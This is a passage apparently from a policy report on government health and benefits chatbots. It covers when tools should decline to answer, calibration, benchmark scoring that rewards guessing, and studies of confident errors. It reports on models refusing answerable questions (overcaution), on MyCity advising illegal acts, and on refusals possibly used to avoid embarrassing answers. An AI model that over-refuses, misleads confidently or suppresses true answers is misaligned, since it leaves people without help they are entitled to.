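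It has also been hard to know whom to ask. Both Makary and Walsh had left by July. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy specialist, said it was unclear who led the agency-wide work. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

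The operator of a public chatbot could print a reference number and date on each answer. A taxpayer who had followed the advice to keep screenshots could then quote the number in a complaint, and staff could find the matching log entry. If a source page turned out to be wrong, staff could also list every answer that had used it.

Keeping logs can expose health details or trade secrets in users' questions. Chew and Yang note that even records about a query, without its text, can reveal what a company's application is about. One compromise is to keep the passages, versions and settings for years but delete the questions and user details much sooner. After that deletion, staff could still count the answers that relied on a faulty page, but they could not warn the people who received them.

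## When a tool should decline to answer

An agency cannot easily take back a wrong answer once people have read it, so it is sometimes better for a tool not to answer. Researchers call this *abstention*. The tool may simply decline, or it may refer the user to a document or a person instead. Whether a tool should abstain depends on what prevents a good answer, how likely the tool is to be right, and how much harm a mistake would do.

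### Why a good answer may be missing

A parent asking about time off school could run into any of these problems:

| Situation | Example | Suitable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The corpus has no answer | "Will the nursery refund her fees?" | Decline and suggest asking the nursery |
| The corpus has the answer, but the search missed it | "Off school" fails to match a table that refers to "the setting" | Search again in other words |
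| The question is ambiguous | "How long is she off for?" | Ask which illness she has |
| The question calls for personal or clinical judgement | "Is she well enough to go back?" | Give the official advice and refer the parent to a nurse or doctor |

A tool can easily mistake a failed search for a gap in the guidance, because in both cases the retrieved passages do not contain the answer. When Xiong and colleagues searched drug labels by keyword, the top ten results included only 80% of the right passages for factual questions. Suppose a tool's search misses 20% of the answers that are in the corpus, and 10 out of every 100 questions have no answer there. The search will then find no answer to 28 questions, 18 of which the corpus does answer. If the tool replied "the guidance does not cover this" to all 28 people, it would misinform 18 of them, and some might conclude that no restriction applies.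 It should try a second search, and if that fails too, "I could not find this" is a safer reply.

Xiong and colleagues also used their refusal questions to test whether models decline when a drug's label lacks the answer. One question is how to monitor BNP, a blood marker, in patients taking the drug New Day, whose label never mentions BNP. The leading models declined about 99% of these questions, but they also declined many that the label does answer. Their refusal scores imply that at least four in ten of their refusals were mistaken, though the exact share depends on the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, had the best refusal score, so an agency can't assume that the model with the best answers also declines at the right times.

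Gaps that arise in practice are probably harder to notice. A term missing from the whole label is a strong clue that the label doesn't answer the question. But a parent may ask about a disease that the guidance covers only for other age groups.

Strict instructions can also make a tool too cautious. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped inventing answers when told to abstain if they lacked evidence, but they declined 10% of the answerable questions.

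Ambiguity is a different problem, because better knowledge of the guidance does not solve it. If half the parents who type "how long is she off for?" mean measles, a tool that answers for measles will be wrong for the other half. The tool can avoid this by asking which illness the parent means. When only two readings are likely, it may be quicker to answer both ("4 days for measles, 5 for rubella"), and when every reading leads to the same answer, the tool does not need to ask.

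Questions that call for judgement often have a factual part that the tool can still answer. It can tell the parent that UKHSA advises 4 full days and full recovery, and leave it to someone who can see the child to judge whether she has recovered. Similarly, GOV.UK Chat could have explained the published inheritance tax rules to Which? and left planning for a particular estate to an adviser.

If the search finds a relevant page but the model has low confidence in its summary, the tool can show the passage itself instead of declining to answer, as Ive and colleagues did with clinical guidelines.

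### How likely to be right is likely enough

Suppose a right answer is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth nothing. If the chance of being right is q, the average value of answering is:

qb − (1 − q)c

The tool should answer when this is more than zero, which rearranges to:

q > c/(b + c)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm (c) as a right one does good (b), then c = 9b, and the tool should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 9b/10b, or 90%. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm, that chance must be at least 99%.

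The bar applies to each question separately. A tool that is right 90% of the time overall may be 99% likely to be right about a registration deadline and 50% likely to be right about capital gains tax. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good (c = 9b), the tool should answer only the question about the deadline. The harm c also varies between questions, so one bar for the whole tool will be too strict for some topics and too loose for others.

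### Why tests reward guessing

An accuracy score in effect sets c to zero, because wrong answers and refusals both earn no points. The bar then falls to 0%, and the best strategy is to answer every question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring causes much of the fabrication that persists in language models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

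The argument in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. The paper predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage will invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Models may well invent guidance on rare events, such as chemical spills, for the same reason.

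Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers compare models on tests that rarely give credit for that answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave it no credit, and the tenth could score it below an answer with factual errors. The multiple-choice version of PubHealthBench also counts a refusal as wrong. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a point when the search fails.

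OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. A version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model had slightly higher accuracy but made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, the scores would be −51 and −4, and both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

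Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the rule above with b = 1, so the penalty is 9 at a 90% threshold and 3 at 75% (the paper prints 2, which appears to be an error). They want the mainstream benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main rankings still reward guessing.

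In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues added a simple safeguard to four leading models. Each model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines if they do not.

| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Score without safeguard, errors cost 1 | Score with safeguard, errors cost 1 |
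| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that included a stated penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

One objection to tools that decline to answer is that people would not tolerate them. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that OpenAI's proposal would reduce hallucinations but argues that it would make the user's experience worse. This is a serious worry for a company selling a general chatbot, but it matters less to a health agency, which does not compete for subscribers and can offer a link or a phone number when its tool declines. The agency's users can still go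 elsewhere, however.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. An agency can set the threshold itself in its tool's standing instructions, but this works only if the model follows the threshold and its confidence matches how often it is right.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good (c = 9b), so the tool should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. If it assigns 95% confidence to a group of answers but only 80% of them are right, it gives those answers, and each is worth 0.8b − 1.8b = −b on average. If it instead assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right 95% of the time, it declines to give them and loses an average benefit of 0.5b each time.

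The rule therefore needs *calibration*, which means that a system's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if weather forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. To test a tool, developers group its answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of answers in each group that were right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
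| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 5 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers, which here is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

An agency needs to know whether a tool gives wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, which a low calibration error does not guarantee. If GOV.UK Chat is right 90% of the time, it could attach "90% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that figure to decide which answers to withhold. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that is always wrong and always 0% confident, which has no calibration error.

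High accuracy requirements are hard to check. For each group of questions, evaluators need to see about 300 answers without an error to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%.

Another test uses no confidence figures. The tester states a target accuracy, such as 90%, and checks whether at least that share of the model's answers are correct, leaving out the questions it declines. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It suits public tools because what matters to the user is whether the tool answers.

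### How well current models do

Without documents to consult, leading models answer too often. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 of them on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate science, and told them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% of their answers wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 100, a model that answers everything and gets 90% right averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while declining everything would score zero.

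The four models in the *Nature* study declined more often as the stated bar rose, but not enough to keep any of them from scoring below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the safeguard. The studies' results may differ because of the questions they used, since a model can probably detect that it lacks an obscure date more easily than it can detect an error in its reasoning. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that leading models responded erratically to stated thresholds on hard mathematics.

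When given a whole drug label, the leading models instead declined too often. A tool that retrieves passages could therefore decline too often or too rarely, depending on its instructions and its search. General benchmark results don't predict which, so the agency has to test its own tool on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

Training can help more than instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with a penalty for wrong answers. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of questions, while refusals rose from almost none to 34%. They saw a similar trade-off on medical questions. However, each model had one fixed level of caution, so an agency that wants different levels for questions about opening hours and questions about medicines would need several models.

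Earlier attempts to train one model to follow any stated bar had failed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a step in a common training method. The method compares several attempts at the same question and divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores. Suppose half the attempts decline, for 0 points, and half are wrong:

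- With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5 and the spread is 0.5, so declining gets +1 and a wrong answer gets −1.
- With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the spread is 4.5, so the results are again +1 and −1.

The size of the penalty disappears, so the model cannot learn to be more careful when the stakes are higher. He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, which would otherwise have dominated the training. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their small model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

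This is real progress, but 81% is still below the 90% target. Training and testing also covered only targets up to 90%, so they don't show whether the method can meet a 99% target.

### Fewer errors, fewer answers

Requiring a tool to be more confident before it answers reduces errors but leaves more people without an answer. Suppose a well-calibrated tool receives 1,000 questions. It is 99% likely to be right on 500 of them, 92% likely on 300 and 60% likely on 200. If it answers every question, it makes 109 errors on average. If it answers only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, it makes 29 errors on average and declines 200 questions. Raising the threshold to 95% reduces the average to 5 errors, but the tool then declines 500 questions.

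| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Value if c = b | Value if c = 9b | Value if c = 99b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 891 | 109 | 0 | 782 | −90 | −9,900 |
| Answer if at least 90% likely to be right | 771 | 29 | 200 | 742 | 510 | −2,100 |
| Answer if at least 99% likely to be right | 495 | 5 | 500 | 490 | 450 | 0 |

The best policy depends on how much harm an error does. When an error does 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good (c = 99b), even the most cautious policy does no better than declining every question, so a tool in that situation should probably show the official passage or refer people to an expert.

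As a tool declines more questions, it loses more correct answers for each error it avoids. Declining the 200 hardest questions avoids 80 errors but loses 120 correct answers, or 1.5 per error avoided. Declining the next 300 avoids only 24 errors and loses 276 correct answers, or 11.5 per error avoided. Once the threshold for answering is high, improving the tool's search or model is likely to help more than raising the threshold further.

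The same trade-off appears between models with equal knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each correctly described 38.8% of the subjects. Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30% of the subjects, while Gemma hallucinated on 59%. Three other models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half the questions or more, which would make a public tool frustrating to use.

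When one model declines a question, a tool can pass it to another model or to a person. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each question first to their most cautious model and, if it declined, to a less cautious one. This method got 90% right on the mathematics questions, with an average of 1.58 attempts per question. Because the last model in the chain is the least cautious, a health tool using this method would do better to end the chain with a person.

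### What declining costs

The Open Data Institute (ODI) argues that "no advice is better than bad advice" for people asking about government services. That is often true of a single reply, but it doesn't account for what the person does next. Someone who gets no answer may miss a deadline or a payment, or may ask a general chatbot, which rarely declines.

The rule above applies when declining has no value. If declining has value d, the tool should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds (c + d)/(b + c). Suppose c = 9b, and everyone the tool turns away asks a general chatbot that is right 70% of the time. Declining is then worth 0.7b − 2.7b = −2b, and the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. A tool that is 80% likely to be right should therefore answer, because the people it turned away would use a less accurate source.

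If the refusal includes a helpline number, and half the people call it and get the right answer, declining is worth 0.5b − b = −0.5b. The threshold for answering then rises to 85%, so the same tool should decline. A good referral therefore makes declining less harmful. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", which means telling people how to find reliable information themselves. For a parent, that could mean a link to the exclusion table and the number of the local health protection team, provided someone answers the phone.

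Developers can measure part of the harm from refusals by following up with a sample of people whose questions the tool declined. An answer rate, like the one published for GOV.UK Chat, measures how often the tool declines but not whether those people found help.

### Refusals that avoid an awkward answer

An operator can also use a refusal to avoid giving a true but embarrassing answer, as may have happened when America.gov stopped answering questions about grocery prices. Under the rule, a tool should decline because it is too likely to be wrong or because a mistake would do the user too much harm, and embarrassment to the government affects neither the chance of error nor the harm to the user.

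A refusal made because the operator has excluded a topic looks the same to users as a cautious one, particularly if the tool always uses the same stock phrase. It would help if the tool gave its reason, such as "I could not find a page on this", "this depends on your medical history" or "the operator has excluded this topic". People could check these claims, using a published list of excluded topics for the last one.

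Outsiders can also test a tool with pairs of questions that the official record answers equally well, where only one answer is awkward for the government. They might ask whether grocery prices rose under the previous president and whether they have risen under the current one. If the tool repeatedly answers the first and declines the second, a lack of evidence is probably not the reason.

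## What a confident error can cause

A tool may answer a question it should have declined, and give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a correct one. This error leads to harm only if a reader believes the answer and acts on it, nobody catches the mistake in time, and the action causes a loss.

### From screen to harm

Suppose a nursery manager asks how long a child with measles must stay away, and the tool answers "2 days after the rash started" instead of 4. The manager believes it and tells the parents, who bring the child back too early. Nobody at the nursery knows the right figure, and a baby too young for the vaccine catches measles.

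| Link | What can break it |
| --- | --- |
| The answer is wrong | Better search, or a tool that declines |
| The manager believes it | A sign of doubt, or the official table shown beside the answer |
| The manager acts on it | A second step, such as a call to the local health protection team |
| Nobody catches it | A parent or colleague who knows the rule |
| The act causes a loss | Luck, or classmates who are already immune |

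Suppose a tool gives 10,000 answers a week and 5% contain a serious error. If readers believe half of the wrong answers and act on 60% of those, and someone else catches 80% of the resulting mistakes, then 30 people come to harm each week (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2). If nobody else catches the mistakes, the figure is 150.

Public chatbots often remove the last human check on an answer. Someone who asks GOV.UK Chat instead of calling a helpline has no adviser to notice a misunderstanding. Where a check remains, a wrong answer plausible enough to convince the reader may well convince the checker too.

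### Why readers believe wrong answers

The wording of an answer gives readers little warning that it is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions and found that 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Most of these were plain statements, and only 2% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The models hedged more often when they were wrong (25% of answers) than when they were right (11%), but 40% of unhedged answers were still wrong.

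The researchers also removed a key detail from each question, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer only a third of the time. When they guessed wrong, they hedged about as rarely as they did on clear questions. A parent who types "how long is she off for?" could therefore get an answer about the wrong disease, with no sign in the wording that it was a guess. These models had no documents to consult, so their error rates do not apply to a tool with retrieval, but such a tool might also state guesses without hedging.

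People are also poor at detecting an unreliable assistant unless someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded participants 48% of the time.

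The questions were unusually hard, and in an earlier check people had chosen the right answer from two options only 47% of the time. People who use official guidance may be in a similar position, since they ask because they do not know the answer. They also get feedback late or not at all. A landlord may learn of a mistake when the tax bill arrives, and a parent who sent a child back to nursery too early may never hear who caught measles.

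### Whether warnings, hedges and links help

Most chatbots carry a short warning that they can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, an experiment with 500 people, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared such a warning with fuller explanations of the risks. The explanations lowered trust in chatbots for health information by a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. A warning that applies to every answer can make people more suspicious of good answers as well as bad ones.

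Hedging only the wrong answers works better, but the tool has to identify them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed exactly on an AI partner's mistakes, and people's acceptance of those mistakes fell from 59% to 34%. When the hedges were instead based on the model's own uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong answers and 13 right ones. Acceptance then fell about as much for correct answers as for flagged errors, and neither change was statistically significant.

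*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether links are a better safeguard, since they let the reader check the source. In the study, 46 doctors in dermatology used a retrieval tool that cites its sources. Each doctor answered a question alone, saw the tool's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and then gave a final answer.

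A link to a real page that seems to support a wrong answer can persuade even a careful reader. When the doctor was right at first and the tool was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no source supported the tool, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, the doctors were rating the sources one by one, which is far more checking than most users of a public chatbot do.

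### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on what members of the public do with a chatbot's medical advice. The University of Oxford researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

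The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant did up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
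| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using the models | Better | No significant difference |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot. The chatbots had no measurable effect on people's choice of what to do, which matters more for safety than naming the condition.

Users often left out symptoms, and the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models named about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were barely more accurate.

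A small change in wording could also reverse the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but only one wrote that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o told that user to go to the emergency room and the other to rest in a dark room.

The models did well alone and badly with people only when the task was to name conditions, though this is often repeated as the overall result. When the task was to decide what to do, the models alone were right just 56% of the time, so even users who copied them perfectly would have gained only about 13 percentage points. The task was also harder than most questions about official guidance. A parent who asks how long a child with measles must stay off school has already named the disease, so there is less to leave out. The result applies more directly to a parent who describes a rash and asks what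 to do.

Results on exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict how real users would do. Models playing the patient named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than people did. An agency that tests its chatbot only with simulated users could therefore miss problems that real users would have.

### Evidence from newer models

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but there seems to be no published repeat of the trial with them. The closest recent studies each leave out part of it:

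- A 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, used 60 written cases and no real users. According to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*, it recommended slower care than needed in 51.6% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the design of such tests accounts for some of the failures they find.
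- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) did involve the public, with a study offered to 5,960 American adults preparing to see a doctor. It compared a plain chatbot with two more structured ones, and clinicians rated all three about equally safe. No group went without a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better on their own.
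- *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, in which clinical officers worked with or without a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and reviewers linked no serious adverse event to the model.

The Kenyan trial is the only one of these studies that measured patient outcomes. Its results are reassuring about tools that advise trained staff, who can reject a bad suggestion, but they are little guide to the safety of a chatbot that a parent uses alone.

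### How much harm an error does

Two answers can be equally wrong and differ greatly in what they cost. These four errors would each count as one mistake in an accuracy score:

| Error | Who bears the loss | Who might catch it | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nursery reads that a child with measles can return after 2 days, not 4 | Other children and their families | A parent, or the health protection team | No, once the virus has spread |
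| An answer about the MMR vaccine omits that people with severely weakened immune systems should not have it | The patient | The nurse who asks about health before the injection | Often not |
| A drug company's tool misses a study that the FDA requires | The company, and patients waiting for the drug | The company's experts, then the FDA | Usually, after months of delay |
| A chatbot tells an eligible mother in England that she cannot get the Sure Start Maternity Grant | Her family | Probably nobody | Only until the baby is six months old |

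The vaccine error could do the most harm to one person, but a nurse can catch it before giving the injection. The benefit error does far less harm each time, usually a loss of £500, but it is less likely to be caught, because a person who does not claim has no contact with the office that could correct her. If 2,000 eligible mothers received that answer and gave up, they would lose £1 million between them, and an agency that looked only for dramatic errors would miss it.

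The harm from an error also depends on its direction. If a child should stay home for 4 days, answering "5 days" makes the child miss an extra day of school, whereas answering "2 days" can expose a whole class. The cost c in the rule for when to answer should therefore reflect both the topic of a question and the mistakes a tool is likely to make on it.

### The same error thousands of times

Staff who answer questions from the public also make mistakes, but different people tend to make different ones. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the same deadline. If each speaks to an adviser who has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others, about 500 will get the wrong date, almost always between 450 and 550. If they all ask one tool that always gives the same answer and has a 5% chance of being wrong about that deadline, there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance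 that all 10,000 are.

The average is 500 in both cases, but the consequences differ. A caller who doubts one adviser can ring back and reach another, but someone who asks the same tool again, or asks a neighbour who used it, gets the same wrong date and takes this as confirmation. Some harms also grow faster than the number of mistakes. A few nurseries that readmit children too early may cause a few extra infections, but if every nursery in a city does so in the same week, each outbreak can make the others worse.

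One advantage of a shared error is that a single correction fixes it for everyone who asks afterwards. Correcting the scattered mistakes of hundreds of advisers requires training, which takes longer and never removes them all.

Real tools and staff fall between these extremes. Advisers who work from the same faulty manual will all repeat its mistake, and chatbots sometimes give different answers to nearly identical questions, as GPT-4o did with the two headaches. A tool can also push many people in the same direction without repeating one error word for word. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with a hospital chatbot in Sichuan, raises the possibility that a model trained to be cautious about medication will lead many patients to ask their doctors for tests instead of drugs.

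### What the BMJ Open audit measured

The often-quoted figure that chatbots get half of medical questions wrong comes from an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, the researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers. They classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson acting without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm.

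According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The chatbots declined to answer only two questions and gave few caveats. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. This is a sensible way to look for weak points, but it makes 49.6% a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get a bad answer, as they acknowledge in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. If one real question in ten were of this kind and chatbots gave problematic answers to 10% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 14%. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* describes a 2026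 audit that put 20 standard questions on hand, foot and mouth disease to five chatbots and rated 10 of the 100 answers unsafe. The two audits defined a bad answer differently, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide to the effect of harder questions.

The audit's results also depend on its choice of topics, since the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where official advice is plentiful, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. The audit tested general chatbots on models that are now old, and it examined only their answers, not the effects of acting on them.

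### Errors in official settings

A known error can stay in use for a long time, as it did with New York City's MyCity chatbot. The city announced the chatbot in October 2023 as an AI tool to help business owners deal with local government. In 2024, reporters at The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it advised people to break the law. For example, according to VICE, it said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

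Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, said he had told his team to fix the problems. The city left the chatbot running and strengthened the warning on its page, telling users to "always double-check" the answers (THE CITY, 2024). The small business owners whom the tool was meant to help therefore had to catch its errors themselves. A later audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) found that the chatbot still appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

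In January 2026, almost two years after the reporters' tests, The Markup (2026) reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, intended to shut the chatbot down to save money, although his office had no date yet. VICE described it as already gone. The tests prove that the tool gave advice that was illegal to follow, but they do not show whether any employer took workers' tips because of it.

AI's role was never in doubt in the New York case, but it is less certain in the May 2025 report on children's health from the US government's Make America Healthy Again Commission. According to PolitiFact, at least seven of the report's citations were faulty. Four named papers that do not exist, and three misdescribed real ones. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and did not confirm that anyone had used AI. eWeek's *Alleged AI Controversy* notes that some of the report's web links contained "oaicite",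 a marker that OpenAI's models attach to citations. This is good evidence that someone used such a model for at least part of the work, but it does not establish who did so or whether the model invented the four papers.

The government corrected the report online. If it had not, a chatbot limited to official documents could have retrieved the report and correctly cited it, and a reader who followed the link would have found a genuine government page. Invented sources, like those FDA staff say Elsa produced, do more damage once they appear in a document that other tools rely on.

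### Whether anyone has come to harm

The published accounts of GOV.UK Chat, America.gov, Elsa and the New York chatbot describe wrong answers but no confirmed injury or financial loss. This is weak evidence of safety, because people who miss a benefit rarely find out, and those who do discover a mistake may not connect it with a chatbot or may no longer have its answer.

In the best-known case where a chatbot's answer seems to have led to serious illness, the chatbot was a general-purpose one. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) recounts that a man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, using either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. His doctors did not have a record of the conversation, so the link between ChatGPT's answer and his decision is partly a reconstruction.

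Research on general chatbots usually does not measure harm either. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, describes a study in which evaluators judged only 31% of ChatGPT's answers to self-diagnosis questions correct. The review notes that the study did not measure actual misdiagnosis or delayed treatment.

### Errors that the tools prevent

An assessment of the harm a tool causes is incomplete unless it also considers the mistakes people would have made without the tool. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors using the tool corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

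The tool corrected 51% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.4% of right ones. If those rates held for everyone, it would help doctors who were right less than about 92% of the time and make more accurate doctors worse. That threshold would be lower if the errors it introduced were more dangerous than those it corrected. Less experienced users may gain the most. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without.

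Some studies make the tools look better than they are. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* reports that a symptom checker, which may not use a language model, was right in 91% of cases based on real patients whose urgency was originally misjudged. It could therefore have prevented some of those errors. But the researchers chose only cases that had gone wrong, so the result excludes patients whom staff assessed correctly but the checker would have misjudged.

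PubHealthBench provides the best comparison for official guidance. Most models given retrieved passages beat the UKHSA staff on its multiple-choice questions. The models' real advantage is probably smaller, because written answers are harder and the staff had to find the right document themselves.

Whether a tool prevents more errors than it causes depends on what it replaces. Suppose 10,000 people use a tool that is right 90% of the time. If they would otherwise have used a general chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the tool prevents a net 1,000 errors. If they would otherwise have called an adviser who is right 95% of the time, it adds a net 500 errors.

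## How many errors, and of what kind, are acceptable

A tool that prevents more errors than it causes can still make too many, or make them on the wrong topics. An agency therefore has to decide before release how many errors, and of what kind, it will accept. A single accuracy score is a poor basis for that decision because it doesn't show how many people get a bad answer or what is wrong with it.

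### What 90% means in numbers

GOV.UK Chat received about 26,000 questions in its two pilots. If it had answered 88% of them, and 90% of those answers had been accurate, about 2,290 of its 22,880 answers would have been inaccurate. The true count is unknown, because the 88% applies only to in-scope questions and both percentages are for a later version than most pilot users saw.

Many of the 2,290 answers would be incomplete rather than false. If nine in ten were incomplete, about 230 people would have read something false. If only half were incomplete, about 1,140 would have. The accuracy score is 90% in both cases, but an agency might accept the first result and reject the second.

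The number of answers that fall short also grows with use. The tool received over 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after its release. At that pace and with the same assumptions, about 9,800 answers a year would fall short.

### As reliable as the published page

Under the strictest candidate standard, an answer should be as reliable as the page it comes from. An agency checks a page before publishing it, and readers trust the tool because it carries the agency's name. It is hard to see why an agency should send one person a sentence it would not put on its website, since nobody else can spot a mistake in a private answer. The Government Digital Service already assesses GOV.UK Chat's answers against the standards for published content.

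No current tool meets this standard, so an agency that took it literally would release no tool. Even an error-free guidance page doesn't guarantee that the reader gets the right answer. Harris and colleagues tested UKHSA staff who could search the web, where the official guidance was available, and the staff still got 12% of the questions wrong.

A narrower standard avoids both objections. The tool may leave out some of what the page says, as long as it links to the page, but it must never contradict the page. This is still demanding, but a good tool could come close to meeting it.

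### At least as good as the alternative

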